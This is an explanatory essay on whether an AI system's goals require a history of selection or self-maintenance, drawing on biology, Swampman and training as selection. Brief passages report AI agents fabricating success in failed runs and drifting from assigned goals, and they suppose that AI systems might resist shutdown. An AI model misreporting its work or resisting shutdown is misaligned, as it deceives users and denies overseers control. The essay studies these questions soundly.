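# Whether an AI system's goals require a history of selection and self-maintenance, or whether imitation can be enough

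## What it means for a system to have a goal

A goal is an end towards which a system's activity tends, such as a temperature, a place or a finished piece of work. The study of goals, functions and purposes is called teleology, and for most of its history it dealt with living things and people. In the 1940s, Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow extended it to machines. They argued that all goal-directed behaviour depends on negative feedback, in which signals from the target correct the system's course towards it, as in a homing torpedo. Large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, have complicated the subject because they learn from text by people, who write a great deal about what they want. When such a program works on a task, it plans, meets obstacles and tries again, much as a person would. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree over whether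 this behaviour shows a real goal, a goal derived from the system's makers, or a copy of how goal-directed beings talk and act.

### Three systems

The simplest case is a thermostat with its dial at 20 degrees. In the old mechanical kind, a strip of two metals bends as the room cools and closes a circuit, which turns the boiler on. As the room warms, the strip straightens and the boiler goes off.

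The bacterium *Escherichia coli* can swim up a sugar gradient without a map. It swims in straight runs, separated by tumbles that leave it pointing in a random direction. Its receptors detect whether the concentration is rising or falling over time. *Response of Escherichia coli chemotaxis pathway to pyrimidine deoxyribonucleosides* describes how an attractant lowers the level of a signal that makes the cell tumble, so runs up the gradient last longer than runs down it.

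The disputed case is a language model working as an agent on a software task, such as repairing a program that fails its tests. The model only produces text. A surrounding program, called the scaffold, extracts commands from that text, runs them on a computer, and returns the output as text for the model to continue from. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or the allowed steps run out.

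How a language model is trained bears on nearly every argument about its goals. Developers first train it to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, adjusting its billions of internal numbers a little at a time. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want, such as helpful answers to questions. Both stages are imitation learning, since the model learns to reproduce what its training text contains. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a test or a rating scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever the model did in the attempts that scored well. This doesn't require worked solutions, so the model can learn methods that nobody demonstrated. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated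 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The common remark that a language model "just predicts text" therefore describes the start of its training better than the end.

### Persistence and plasticity

Two marks of goal-directedness, persistence and plasticity, go back to the mid-century philosophers Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel. Persistence is the tendency to return to course after a disturbance. For example, a torpedo may veer towards a passing pod of whales, then swing back towards its target ship. Plasticity is the ability to reach the same end from different starting points and by different routes.

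A thermostat can recover from disturbances and reach the same temperature from different starting points, but only in a minimal way. If an open window cools the room, the thermostat turns on the boiler until the room is back at 20 degrees, and it does the same whether the room starts at 5 degrees or 17. But running the boiler is its only way to warm the room. If the boiler breaks, the thermostat keeps closing its circuit to no effect until someone repairs it.

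For the bacterium there are numbers. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, define persistence as

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

where N is the number of moves, G the number that go towards the goal, and R the share that a randomly moving thing would make towards it by luck. They applied the formula to recordings of *E. coli* in a narrow channel with an attractant at one end. Nothing else in the channel favoured either direction, so R was 0.5. Over most of the channel P came out at about 0.04, which works out at 52 moves in every 100 up the gradient and 48 down. The bias is tiny, and a bacterium makes a living by it.

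Lee and McShea measure plasticity as Q = 1/S, where S is the extra path length travelled for each extra unit of starting distance. Something that moves straight to its target has an S of 1 and so a Q of 1. The bacteria scored 0.71 for one finishing line and 0.50 for another further up the channel, counting only those that arrived while the camera was running. A human volunteer, feeling with one fingertip for a heat source under a metal plate, scored mostly between 0.08 and 0.47 on persistence and 0.18 on plasticity. Lee and McShea say the tasks differed too much to conclude that bacteria are more plastic than people. Their results do support treating goal-directedness as a matter of degree, with at least two components that need not vary together.

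Bacteria also have more than one way to move toward a chemical attractant. *Dual chemotaxis strategy of bacteria in porous media* reports that in cramped, disordered surroundings they bias the angle of their turns as well as the length of their runs, and that the biased turning accounts for most of their progress where space is tightest.

Software agents also show both marks, but unevenly. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 runs by seven models under three scaffolds. Of the successful runs, 71 per cent had recovered from at least one error, typically within about five steps. Agents responded to some sign of trouble before the point of no return in 92 per cent of the runs that eventually succeeded, against 37 per cent of those that failed. Some of the failures look more like the thermostat with the broken boiler. In 15 per cent of failed runs, the agent spent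 most of its remaining steps on the approach that had already failed. In one run, a command to enter a folder failed silently at step 2, and the agent built a website in the wrong place before an error message appeared at step 23.

These were mostly 2025 models, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports quick progress, so the failure rates are probably more out of date than the pattern of recovery. *Agent-Diff* (2026) lists fourteen ways agents respond to obstacles. Some are different routes, such as switching tools, going back for missing information or abandoning the approach, but repeating the same action is also on the list. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models kept roughly the same ranking across four composite tasks, which is some evidence that the trait belongs to the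 model and not just to the task.

Persistence and plasticity are too widespread to be reliable marks of goal-directedness. A marble in a bowl returns to the bottom after a nudge, and does so from any point on the side. Nagel wanted to exclude the marble because it has no internal parts that respond to one another, while McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, count it as goal-directed to a very low degree. The marks also miss cases that everyone wants to include. As Okasha (2022) points out in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, people often pursue a goal erratically or drop it at the first setback. A salmon can also head for its home stream after the stream has dried up. Okasha thinks a system's behaviour leaves its goal heavily underdetermined. That seems right even for the thermostat, whose behaviour fits "keep the room at 20" and "keep the strip straight"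 equally well. Goal-directedness, then, is a pattern that one can observe and sometimes measure, and whether a system that shows plenty of it has a real goal is a separate question.

### Functions and felt desires

A heart has the function of pumping blood, but it has no goal. When someone climbs stairs, a faster heartbeat helps keep the body's oxygen supply steady, but that goal belongs to the whole body. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* classes crediting a part with a goal that only the whole has as a form of the metonymic fallacy. Similarly, Tugby, in *Teleology*, gives a thermostat's metal strip the function of gauging temperature but counts the thermostat as the goal-directed system.

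People can easily make the same mistake with software agents by crediting the model alone with what it and its scaffold do together. In Zhao and colleagues' data, GPT-5 passed 34 per cent of its tasks under one scaffold and 45 per cent under another, and Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 19 per cent to 40 per cent.

A single behaviour can have a goal that differs from its function. The philosopher Larry Wright gave the example of freshwater plankton that move up and down through the day, keeping the light around them roughly constant. They track light, but the behaviour evolved because of a benefit that goes along with light. Wright thought this benefit was oxygen, though Okasha says it is more likely escape from predators. Lee and McShea's bacteria are a clearer example. On the usual account, a trait's function is the effect that past selection favoured, so the function of the bacteria's swimming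 is something like finding food. Yet the bacteria in that channel swam towards higher concentrations of a chemical that *E. coli* cannot digest.

Goal-directedness also doesn't require feeling. The thermostat presumably feels nothing as it brings the room to 20 degrees. McShea and Babcock use "wanting" for affective states, which involve some push towards action. They attribute these states to vertebrates and octopuses and leave open what else has them.

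Having a goal can also mean having an inner representation of an end, which is more than a pattern of behaviour but less than a felt want. Researchers who study animal behaviour often call an action "goal-directed" only if such a representation produces it. Okasha describes one of their tests, devised by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson, in which a rat learns to press a lever for food and is then conditioned to dislike the food. A rat that keeps pressing was acting from habit, while one that stops was pressing to get the food. Okasha adds that a representation need not be conscious, so an AI system could pass this kind of test without showing whether it feels anything.

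### Three claims about real goals

Many people will grant the bacterium a goal and hesitate over the thermostat. The dispute is about what, if anything, justifies the difference.

- Real goals need a history of selection that put them there.
- Real goals need self-maintenance, meaning activity by which a system keeps in being the conditions on which its own existence depends.
- Present structure and behaviour suffice, whatever the system's past and whether or not it keeps itself going.

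*How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* presents the selection view. It treats organisms' goals as an expression of natural selection and contrasts them with the set point that somebody programs into a thermostat. Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich represent the self-maintenance view, writing of biological systems that "their goal and their own existence are one and the same thing" (quoted in *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?*). McShea and Babcock hold a version of the third claim broad enough to include hurricanes.

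The usual reason for requiring more than the pattern is that a goal sets a standard by which the system can fail, whereas a marble that comes to rest on a ledge has not failed at anything. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, observe that most philosophers who explain meaning through biological norms base this standard on selection, but propose basing it on self-maintenance instead. The agent that built its website in the wrong folder clearly made a mistake by the user's standard. It is much less clear whether it also failed by a standard of its own, and the three claims give different reasons for saying yes or no.

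A bacterium has a real goal whether goals require a history of selection, self-maintenance, or only the right present structure and behaviour. A thermostat has one only if present structure and behaviour are enough. A language model is harder to classify because reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that scores well, which somewhat resembles selection, but nothing the model does in an ordinary software task repairs or powers its hardware.

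### What makes a goal, and what a system will do

All three claims answer the constitutive question of what makes something a goal. The predictive question is what a system with a given origin will do, and people easily confuse the two. Nagel made a related mistake when he objected to the idea that an inner program makes behaviour goal-directed by arguing that observers cannot see the program. Okasha replies that how we tell whether something has a property does not settle what having it consists in. Similarly, we can predict what a system will do without settling what makes something a goal. A ship's crew can predict that a homing torpedo behind them will turn when they turn without deciding whether it has a goal.

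We can sometimes predict what a system will do without deciding whether it has real goals, as an experiment in *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates. The researchers told language-model agents to maximise profit in a simulated stock market, then pressed them with news and messages in favour of cutting emissions. The newer models kept pursuing profit for 30 steps with almost no deviation. But when they took over from an older, weaker model that had already drifted from the goal, several continued to drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the assigned goal. Anyone who knew that these systems began as predictors of text might have guessed that a long record of drift would lead them to continue it.

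Forecasting an AI system's behaviour often doesn't require settling what makes a goal real. The question matters to forecasts when whatever is supposed to make goals real also affects behaviour. For example, organisms that maintain themselves tend to avoid destruction, so someone who thinks AI systems lack real goals because they lack self-maintenance may infer that they will not resist a shutdown. That prediction may be right, but supporting it takes evidence about how trained systems behave, which a definition of a goal cannot provide.

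Whether a system actually has a goal matters more for responsibility. Zhao and colleagues found that agents fabricated success in 26 per cent of failed runs, usually once the run could no longer succeed. If the agent had no goal of its own, the fabrication is a product defect, and responsibility lies with whoever trained the agent or relied on it without checking. If it did have one, "lying" may be the right word. Even then, blame may require more than a goal. McShea and Babcock cite Harry Frankfurt's view that human responsibility rests on second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires, and a bacterium can have a goal without any of those.

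What counts as having a goal also matters for the welfare of AI systems. On one theory of well-being, a life goes well to the extent that its owner gets what it wants. People stop a great many AI agents halfway through tasks, and if present structure and behaviour are enough for wanting in that sense, those agents may have lost something. If wanting requires a self-maintaining body, today's agents lose nothing when they are stopped. Other philosophers hold that only felt desires count towards well-being, so for them, proof that an agent had a real goal would not settle the question of its welfare.

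## How a history of selection could give a system goals

The view that real goals need a history of selection began as a theory of the functions of body parts. Many biologists think zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. Garson, a philosopher of biology, points out that this explanation should be puzzling, because deterring flies is an effect of the stripes, and an effect normally comes too late to explain its own cause. The selected-effects theory solves the puzzle by explaining a zebra's stripes through what stripes did for its ancestors. Stripes kept flies off earlier zebras, so those zebras left more offspring than plainer ones, and the offspring inherited the stripes.

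### Why hearts are for pumping

Larry Wright reshaped the debate over functions with an article of 1973, and Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, reads much of the later literature as a refinement of Wright's idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* sets out the formula that Wright arrived at. The function of X is Z if and only if

- Z is a consequence of X's being there, and
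- X is there because it does Z.

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, so pumping is the heart's function. The noise is a by-product because it doesn't explain why animals have hearts, even though a doctor can hear a faulty valve in it.

Wright wanted the formula to cover tools as well as organs, but it also assigns functions to things that don't have them. Suppose a man grips a live electric pole, and the current running through him stops him from letting go. The current is a consequence of his grip, and he is still gripping because of the current, so by the formula his grip has the function of conducting electricity. Wright later added that the effect must be a benefit. The formula also has trouble with organs that break down. If a heart can no longer pump, pumping is not among its consequences, so the heart seems to lose its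 function, even though a doctor would say that it is failing to perform it.

Ruth Millikan, in a 1984 book, and Karen Neander, in *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991), both drop the requirement that the part itself must produce the effect and specify the kind of history that "because" stands for. On Neander's definition, an organ's function is whatever organs of that type did that helped the animal's ancestors pass on their genes (including through relatives) and led natural selection to favour the genes for the organ.

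The heart illustrates this definition. Among distant ancestors, some hearts pumped blood better than others. Animals with better hearts tended to live longer and leave more young, which inherited the genes for those hearts. The stronger hearts may also have been louder, in which case selection made hearts louder too. But the definition counts only effects that caused the genes to spread, so it includes pumping blood and excludes making noise, which did nothing to keep the animals alive.

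People often say simply that a trait's function is what selection favoured it for, which Buller takes to be an abbreviation of the full definition. What the short version omits matters because some genes spread by disabling the sperm that lack them. This does the animal no good, yet by the short version alone it would be the genes' function.

Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives a broader definition, which also covers words, customs and tools. A thing has a function if it is a copy of earlier things that had some effect, and if it exists partly because they had that effect. It can also get a function from a mechanism that produced it as a means of performing the mechanism's own function. Suppose a cuttlefish settles on gravel of a colour that no cuttlefish has met before, and its skin changes to match. The new skin pattern never helped an ancestor, but the mechanism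 that made it has the function of hiding the animal, so the pattern has that function too. Millikan calls such functions derived, and the theory relies mostly on them to explain human desires.

William Harvey described the heart's function in 1628, more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory, and several philosophers, including Wright, objected that "function" therefore cannot mean "selected effect". Amundson and Lauder report in *Function without purpose* that Neander defends the definition as what evolutionary biologists now mean by the word. Millikan offers hers as a theory of what functions are, rather than of what anyone means by the word, and this makes it comparable to the discovery that water is H2O. People found water for thousands of years without knowing its chemistry, and Harvey could likewise find a function without knowing about selection.

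### Accidents and failures

In *Teleological functional explanations*, Capraru distinguishes functions from lucky benefits using the example of Bertrand Russell's smoking. Russell survived an aeroplane crash because he was sitting in the smoking section, while the passengers in the non-smoking section died. Surviving crashes plays no part in explaining why Russell smoked, so it wasn't the function of his smoking.

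More importantly for goals, the theory allows for failure. A heart that stops has failed, unlike the marble on its ledge. Even a heart too diseased to pump has pumping as its function, because the function depends on what earlier hearts did and not on what this one can do. The philosopher Robert Cummins equates a part's function with what it contributes to some capacity of a larger system, so on his theory a part must be able to pump to function as a pump. Millikan adds that clouds would then have the function of making rain, their contribution to the water cycle, although clouds aren't for anything.

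The standard can't be what usually happens either, because most sperm never fertilise an egg, even though that is what they are for. Millikan thinks we can't define a thing's function as what it does under normal conditions, because nobody can say which conditions are normal without looking at the past. She imagines that someone throws every mouse except one, Amos, into outer space. If "normal" meant average, the normal conditions for mice would then be those of outer space, and the main thing Amos would be disposed to do under them is explode.

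Selection supplies a purely descriptive standard, which doesn't imply anything about what anyone ought to do. Human knuckles may have evolved partly for punching, but that doesn't give people a reason to punch each other. The standard can also become outdated. Ostriches have wings partly because their remote ancestors flew, so a careless version of the theory would count every ostrich's wings as defective because they don't enable flight. The usual fix is to count only recent selection. Capraru thinks nobody has yet properly explained how a trait can lose a function when performing that function in the past helped cause the trait to exist.

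### From a function to a desire

Millikan extends her theory from organs such as hearts to goals by looking at behaviour. A cat that stalks a bird and misses was still stalking, because words like "stalking", "fleeing" and "looking for" classify behaviour by its aim, not its result. On her theory, the cat's creeping counts as an attempt to catch the bird because earlier cats caught prey that way, and that success is why cats still creep. Wright instead holds that an animal does something for the sake of a goal if doing it tends to bring the goal about and the animal does it because of that tendency. Millikan objects that this makes failed attempts marginal cases, and that nobody can say how strong the tendency has to be. Most mating displays may well attract no mate, but they are still mating displays.

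This step from function to goal has its own difficulty, because selection favours whole chains of effects. Creeping up on birds led to catching them, which led to eating, surviving and having kittens, and every link helped to spread the genes. The theory needs a reason to say that the cat's goal is the bird and not the kittens. A common answer is to pick the effect most specific to the mechanism. Stalking contributes specifically to catching prey, while nearly everything in a cat contributes to having kittens.

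That is sensible, but it leaves unclear what goal Lee and McShea's bacteria had in the case of the indigestible chemical. Their goal may have been food, which they failed to reach. If their goal was the chemical, it came from how bacteria work now, and history supplied only the function.

Strong wind can push a homing pigeon off course, but the pigeon adjusts and gets home. Capraru calls home the pigeon's "homestate", meaning a state that a system tends to reach by adjusting to circumstances, whatever its history. Capraru uses history only to explain the functions of parts. A part gets its function by having helped ancestors reach their homestates. Capraru doesn't think a homestate amounts to a purpose by itself, but the proposal shows that one can accept a historical theory of the heart's function without tracing the pigeon's pursuit of home to selection.

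Some philosophers go further and derive what a mental state is about from its function, an approach called teleosemantics. David Papineau, in *Teleosemantics* (2016), follows Millikan in explaining it through monkeys' alarm calls. The other monkeys' response to a call determines what the call means. Suppose a call sends them up a tree, and climbing trees has helped monkeys because it gets them away from leopards. The call then means that a leopard is nearby, even when the caller has mistaken a log for one.

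On the theory that goals come from a history of selection, a desire is for whatever it has the function of bringing about. Thirst is a simple example. When an animal's blood becomes too salty, its brain enters a state that makes it look for water. In the animal's ancestors, that state led to drinking, and those that drank lived to breed. The state exists because it led to drinking, so drinking is its function and is what the thirsty animal desires. An animal that arrives at a dry waterhole has therefore failed by a standard that belongs to its own thirst, whether or not anyone observes it.

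Human desires are harder to explain by selection. No ancestor benefited from wanting a bookcase, and selection can hardly have favoured the wish to remain childless. Millikan explains such desires through derived functions. Selection favoured a mechanism that forms desires, and each new desire gets its function from that mechanism, as a cuttlefish's new skin pattern gets its function from the camouflage mechanism. She holds that people's conscious purposes have functions that match their contents. But the mechanism's evolutionary history is the same whether it produces a wish for a bookcase or a bicycle, so the difference has to come from what the person has learned and how their mind is working now. Evolution explains why people have desires at all much better than it explains what any particular desire is for. Some teleosemanticists count learning as a further kind of selection, which helps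 explain desires that experience has rewarded, but helps less with a desire someone has just formed.

A rival theory, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, does not appeal to history. On this theory, thirst is a desire for water because it typically leads an animal to get water, and getting water ends the thirst. The animal at the dry waterhole has failed by that standard too. Papineau, a leading defender of the historical view, grants that such theories can count some mental states as correct and others as incorrect without appealing to the past. That is a large concession, since the main reason for appealing to history was the need for a standard of failure.

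### Swampman

In a 1987 essay, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys his body in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a nearby dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to carry on writing his articles, and nobody can tell the difference. Davidson thought that Swampman could not recognise Davidson's friends, because it had never met them, and that its words would mean nothing.

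Millikan's *On Swampkinds* (1996) compares Davidson's Swampman with a similar story she published in 1984. Davidson was concerned that the copy had no personal past in which he might have learned what things were, while Millikan was concerned that the copy had no evolutionary past. On the selected-effects theory, Swampman's heart isn't for pumping, because the pumping of earlier hearts doesn't explain why it exists.

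Suppose Swampman is thirsty. His blood is salty and his mouth is dry, so he goes to the kitchen. If the tap is off, he looks in the fridge. If someone asks what he is doing, he says he wants a drink. He is as persistent and flexible about it as Davidson would have been, so it is hard to believe that he wants nothing merely because of how he came into existence. Yet the theory that explains what Davidson's thirst is for implies that Swampman's isn't for anything.

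Millikan accepts this result but denies that it counts against her theory. She thinks Swampman would deceive people in the same way that fool's gold has deceived people who knew what "gold" meant. In the actual world, nothing nearly as complex as a human body has ever appeared without a history of selection, so complex goal-seeking behaviour is an excellent sign of purpose. But it is only a sign, just as turning litmus paper red is a sign of acidity and not what acidity consists in. Swampman would feel certain that he wanted a drink, but Millikan rejects the assumption behind that certainty, which is that people can tell what they intend simply by looking inward.

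*On Swampkinds* adds the argument that the science of human psychology doesn't cover Swampman. A student who dissects one frog learns about frogs in general, because frogs are copies of earlier frogs and selection has kept them alike. Millikan calls such a group a real kind, meaning that its members resemble one another for a good reason, so studying a few gives knowledge of the rest. Humans are a real kind. Swampman and Davidson belong to another one because they have the same physical make-up, but that match is Swampman's only connection to humans in general. Millikan writes that if Swampman's brain would make good soup for a cannibal, then making soup is as much its function as thinking.

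That is hard to accept, because on this view Swampman's heart would not have malfunctioned if it stopped an hour later, even though a cardiologist would know what was wrong and how to treat it. The comparison with fool's gold is also weaker than it looks, since fool's gold behaves differently from gold when heated or put in acid, while no examination of Swampman's body or behaviour could distinguish his thirst from Davidson's.

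The philosopher Peter Schulte makes a version of this objection. Being made of H2O explains how water behaves, but the present wiring of a thirsty creature's brain explains its behaviour, and Swampman shares that wiring. Papineau agrees about the wiring, but thinks that what a kind consists in depends on why the same features occur together in so many separate cases. Swallows, bats and dragonflies all have sharp senses, agile flight and large mouths because each had to catch insects in flight, and selection favoured what helped. Papineau argues that mental representation is the same sort of kind. It evolved many times, with similar features each time because the selection pressures were similar. He concludes that selection is part of what representation is, and that Swampman therefore has no representations.

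An opponent can accept all of this about swallows and bats and conclude only that selection is the usual cause of representation. Papineau acknowledges that his argument also depends on what the world happens to contain. If swamp creatures were common, representing creatures would not all share a history of selection, and science could not have identified representation with such a history. So the argument defends the theory against an imaginary Swampman, but not against real things that got the same features some other way. AI systems are the obvious candidates, but they are not products of chance, and a defender of the theory may count their training as a kind of selection.

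Richmond (2023), in *What really lives in the swamp*, concedes to Millikan that we can't simply assume Swampman has thoughts, but defends a different use of the thought experiment. Richmond compares Swampman to the cardboard worms that biologists show to toads. A toad will attack card that has the right shape and movement, which shows, without anyone having to believe the card is a worm, that its prey-catching doesn't depend on a worm's other features.

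Richmond similarly imagines sending Davidson to one neuroscience laboratory and Swampman to another, without telling either team which man it has. Both teams would build equally good models and predict their man's behaviour equally well, so explanations of this kind don't depend on history. Defenders of the selection view themselves hold that a scientific notion covers whatever it needs to cover to explain what it is used to explain. If so, the notion used in these explanations doesn't include history.

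The argument works for explanations of how a creature does what it does, but not for explanations of why it has the ability. Davidson gets thirsty because his ancestors needed water, whereas Swampman gets thirsty because of a lightning strike.

In *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, Lalor (1998) looks for a compromise in which Swampman's mental states soon acquire content, once there is the right kind of reason why he continues to have them. For instance, after a few successful trips to the tap, he might keep going there partly because it has got him water. One difficulty with this view is that he would not want anything when he went for his first drink, even though he would want water soon afterwards.

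### Two senses of "optimised"

Abram Demski, who writes about AI safety, puts the choice in terms of two senses of the word "optimised". A thing is historically optimised if some process, such as natural selection or an engineer's work, made it good at something. It is structurally optimised if the best way to predict how it is built is to suppose that something optimised it, whether or not anything did. Swampman is optimised only in the structural sense, because someone who examined him without knowing where he came from would do very well by assuming that each of his organs was good for something.

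Demski is interested in meaning, and he sees a drawback in the structural sense. In a large enough universe, drifting gas will at some point spell out "1+1=2" by chance, and on the structural reading the gas means something. The historical reading avoids this, but it implies that Swampman's thoughts aren't about anything, at least when he first appears. Demski regards which reading to use as a matter of choice. James Diacoumis, whose comments prompted the distinction, thinks the two cases differ because the gas has no mechanism that produces or uses the message, while Swampman has all the mechanisms a human has.

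For functions, the historical sense handles severe damage better than the structural sense does. If a heart has one leaking valve, supposing that it is a pump is still the best way to predict its layout. But that supposition predicts less as the damage gets worse, and a heart so deformed that it no longer resembles a pump isn't structurally optimised for pumping. It still counts as a heart that has failed because of its history.

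The advantage is less clear with desires. Damage to the hypothalamus, a part of the brain, can leave people without any thirst, even when they are dangerously short of water. These people have the evolutionary history that the selected-effects theory requires, but they don't want a drink. Defenders of the theory can agree, because the damaged mechanism fails to produce the desire. But that means they too require something in a person's present state before they will say that she wants anything.

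### How much Swampman refutes

The Swampman thought experiment shows that a creature can behave as if it had goals without having a history of selection. Swampman is a physical duplicate of Davidson, so he would behave as Davidson does, and anyone who knew his structure completely could not predict his behavior any better by learning where he came from. Nobody knows a real brain or a large AI system that well, so in practice a system's origin is still useful evidence about what it will do.

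The Swampman case also makes it very hard to maintain that wanting, in the ordinary sense, requires a history. If Swampman were thirsty, his thirst's lack of a function would be a bad reason to refuse him a glass of water. Millikan and Papineau can keep their definitions as claims about a scientific kind, but it would be a mistake to infer that a creature outside that kind wants nothing in the sense that matters to how people should treat it.

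Swampman is less of a problem for the theory of organs. Asking what hearts are for is partly asking why animals have them, and Swampman's heart has no explanation of that kind. It is odd to say that his heart pumps but isn't for pumping, but that is not a serious objection. Swampman also doesn't count against the weaker claim that a history of selection is one way among others for a system to come to have goals.

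Swampman does not show that the right present structure is enough by itself for having goals, because he has a complete living body. He digests and heals, and he will die if he doesn't drink. Anyone who thinks that goals depend on self-maintenance can agree that he wants a drink and point to his need for one. To test structure alone, the lightning would have to produce something that doesn't keep itself going, such as a computer holding an exact copy of a trained language model. The copy would do the same software tasks as the original, but people who doubted that the original had any goals would have no reason to think the copy had any.

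## Whether training an AI counts as selection

A language model does not reproduce, so if a history of selection gave it goals, the selection must have happened during training. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of the selected-effects theory usually let functions come from natural selection or "some other similar process". Training might count as such a process, but it is hard to say how similar to natural selection it would have to be.

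In *Learning and Selection Processes*, Artiga (2010) holds that selection requires replication, variation and interaction. There must be copies, the copies must differ, and what they do in their surroundings must affect how many more copies are made. Artiga argues that trial-and-error learning meets these conditions. A rat tries actions more or less at random, finds that pressing a lever brings food, and presses it more often afterwards. If each press counts as a copy of earlier ones, lever-pressing has the function of getting food, even though none of the rat's ancestors saw a lever.

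### Learning that recruits an inner state

The philosopher Fred Dretske argued in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that learning can give an inner state a function that evolution never gave it. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates the idea with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. At first, some state of the bird's visual system occurs whenever a red pellet is in view but has no effect on what the bird eats. The bird pecks at various things and likes the pellets, and learning connects that visual state to pecking. The connection forms because the state occurs when red pellets are in view. Pecking in response to a state that occurred at random would not have brought the bird enough food it liked.

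Dretske called this recruitment. Once learning has recruited the visual state, the state has the function of indicating red pellets, and Dretske was willing to call it a simple belief that a pellet is there. The bird can now be wrong, because if it pecks at red gravel, the state has failed to perform its function.

Dretske held that behaviour counts as action only if learning set up the link between the inner state and the behaviour. Daniel Dennett asked why evolution or design could not set up that link equally well. One reply is that a thermostat would then be an agent, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin finds this reply unsatisfying, and it mostly restates the intuition that Dennett was questioning.

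Engineers now design a learning procedure and let it form an AI system's connections. This undermines Dretske's 1993 claim that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible because nothing artificial could be a product of learning. One early success was AlexNet, a program from 2012 that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. After training, some pattern of activity inside AlexNet correlates with pictures of pandas and causes it to answer "panda". Training strengthened the link between the pattern and the answer because the pattern correlated with pandas. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions for agency. Butlin concludes that the conditions are too weak, since AlexNet labels pictures and doesn't pursue anything.

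### Retention without reproduction

Dretske never said exactly what recruitment was or what mechanism might carry it out. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, proposes that in brains the mechanism could be competition between synapses, the connections through which neurons pass signals. Synapses don't reproduce, so Garson has to loosen the usual theory. On the generalised version, a trait's function is whatever it did in the past that helped it either to multiply or to last better than rival traits in the same population. Garson calls the second case, in which a trait lasts while its rivals disappear, differential retention.

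Garson's main example comes from 1960s experiments on kittens. If an experimenter covers one of a kitten's eyes from birth, over the next few months most neurons in its visual cortex come to respond only to the open eye. Disuse alone can't explain this, because a kitten with both eyes covered keeps neurons that respond to both. The active synapses from the open eye must somehow drive out those from the covered eye. Garson concludes that the surviving synapses have the function of carrying visual information, because doing so is what kept them there.

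Garson argues that consistency favors the looser theory, because differential retention works just as well as reproduction for separating functions from accidents, explaining why a trait is there and allowing for malfunction. He therefore sees no good reason to require copying. Millikan can give the kitten's synapses a derived function through the evolved mechanism that produced them, but Garson finds this needlessly roundabout.

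The looser theory also risks giving functions to far too many things. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, yet hardness isn't a function of rocks. Garson answers that the rocks are not a population, because one rock's survival makes no difference to another's. Karen Neander then suggested a pile of rocks in which the hard ones wear down the soft. Garson replied with a measure called linkage, which is the number of pairs that affect each other's chances of survival divided by the number of possible pairs. In a pyramid of ten rocks, 18 of the 45 possible pairs touch, so the linkage is 0.4. When several nerve endings compete for one muscle fibre in a newborn rat, only one can win, so the linkage is close to 1.

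Garson considers requiring a linkage above 0.5 but admits that any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary. The alternative is to treat being a population as a matter of degree, which would give the rocks in the pile a very slight degree of function. *Functions and Populations* (Garson 2024) keeps the requirement that members of a population affect each other's chances, despite objections from several critics.

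Under Hebb's rule, a neuron that often activates another becomes more likely to do so again. Garson denies that this alone creates new functions, because the connection grows stronger without competing against anything. This matters for AI because, on Garson's theory, improvement through experience is not enough for selection.

### One set of weights and no rivals

Almost all modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, which adjusts a large set of internal numbers, called weights, to reduce a measure of error. The training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this many thousands of times.

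Butlin describes training as preserving combinations of weights that have the right effects and modifying those that have the wrong ones. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares weights that reduce error to traits that help organisms survive. It adds that the crucial difference is that mutations are random, while gradient descent changes weights in the direction of lower error.

Under Garson's theory, the obstacle to counting training as selection is the lack of rivals. The lack of randomness doesn't matter, because randomness isn't part of the theory. A training run normally has one current set of weights, and each step replaces it with a slightly different one. The neighbouring settings that would have done worse never existed, so nothing outlasted them. In this respect gradient descent is more like the marble rolling to the bottom of its bowl than like zebras with different stripes.

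Rivals may exist at a smaller scale. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the probabilities must add up to 1, so training that makes one word more likely in a given context makes others less likely. Every word competes with every other, which gives a linkage of 1. The thing that persists is a disposition to produce a certain word in a certain context. Garson suggests that trial-and-error learning may also be best described as the retention of one disposition over another, so it would be hard to count the rat's dispositions as selected and exclude the model's merely because they are in a computer.

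Parts of the network may compete too. If two groups of weights could each learn to predict the same word, and one does so first, little error remains to train the other. But the slower group isn't necessarily eliminated, so this is weaker than the competition between neurons for a muscle fibre.

Developers also train several versions of a model and keep the best. This is selection among real rivals, but the developers do the selecting, so any functions it produces may be only purposes they imposed.

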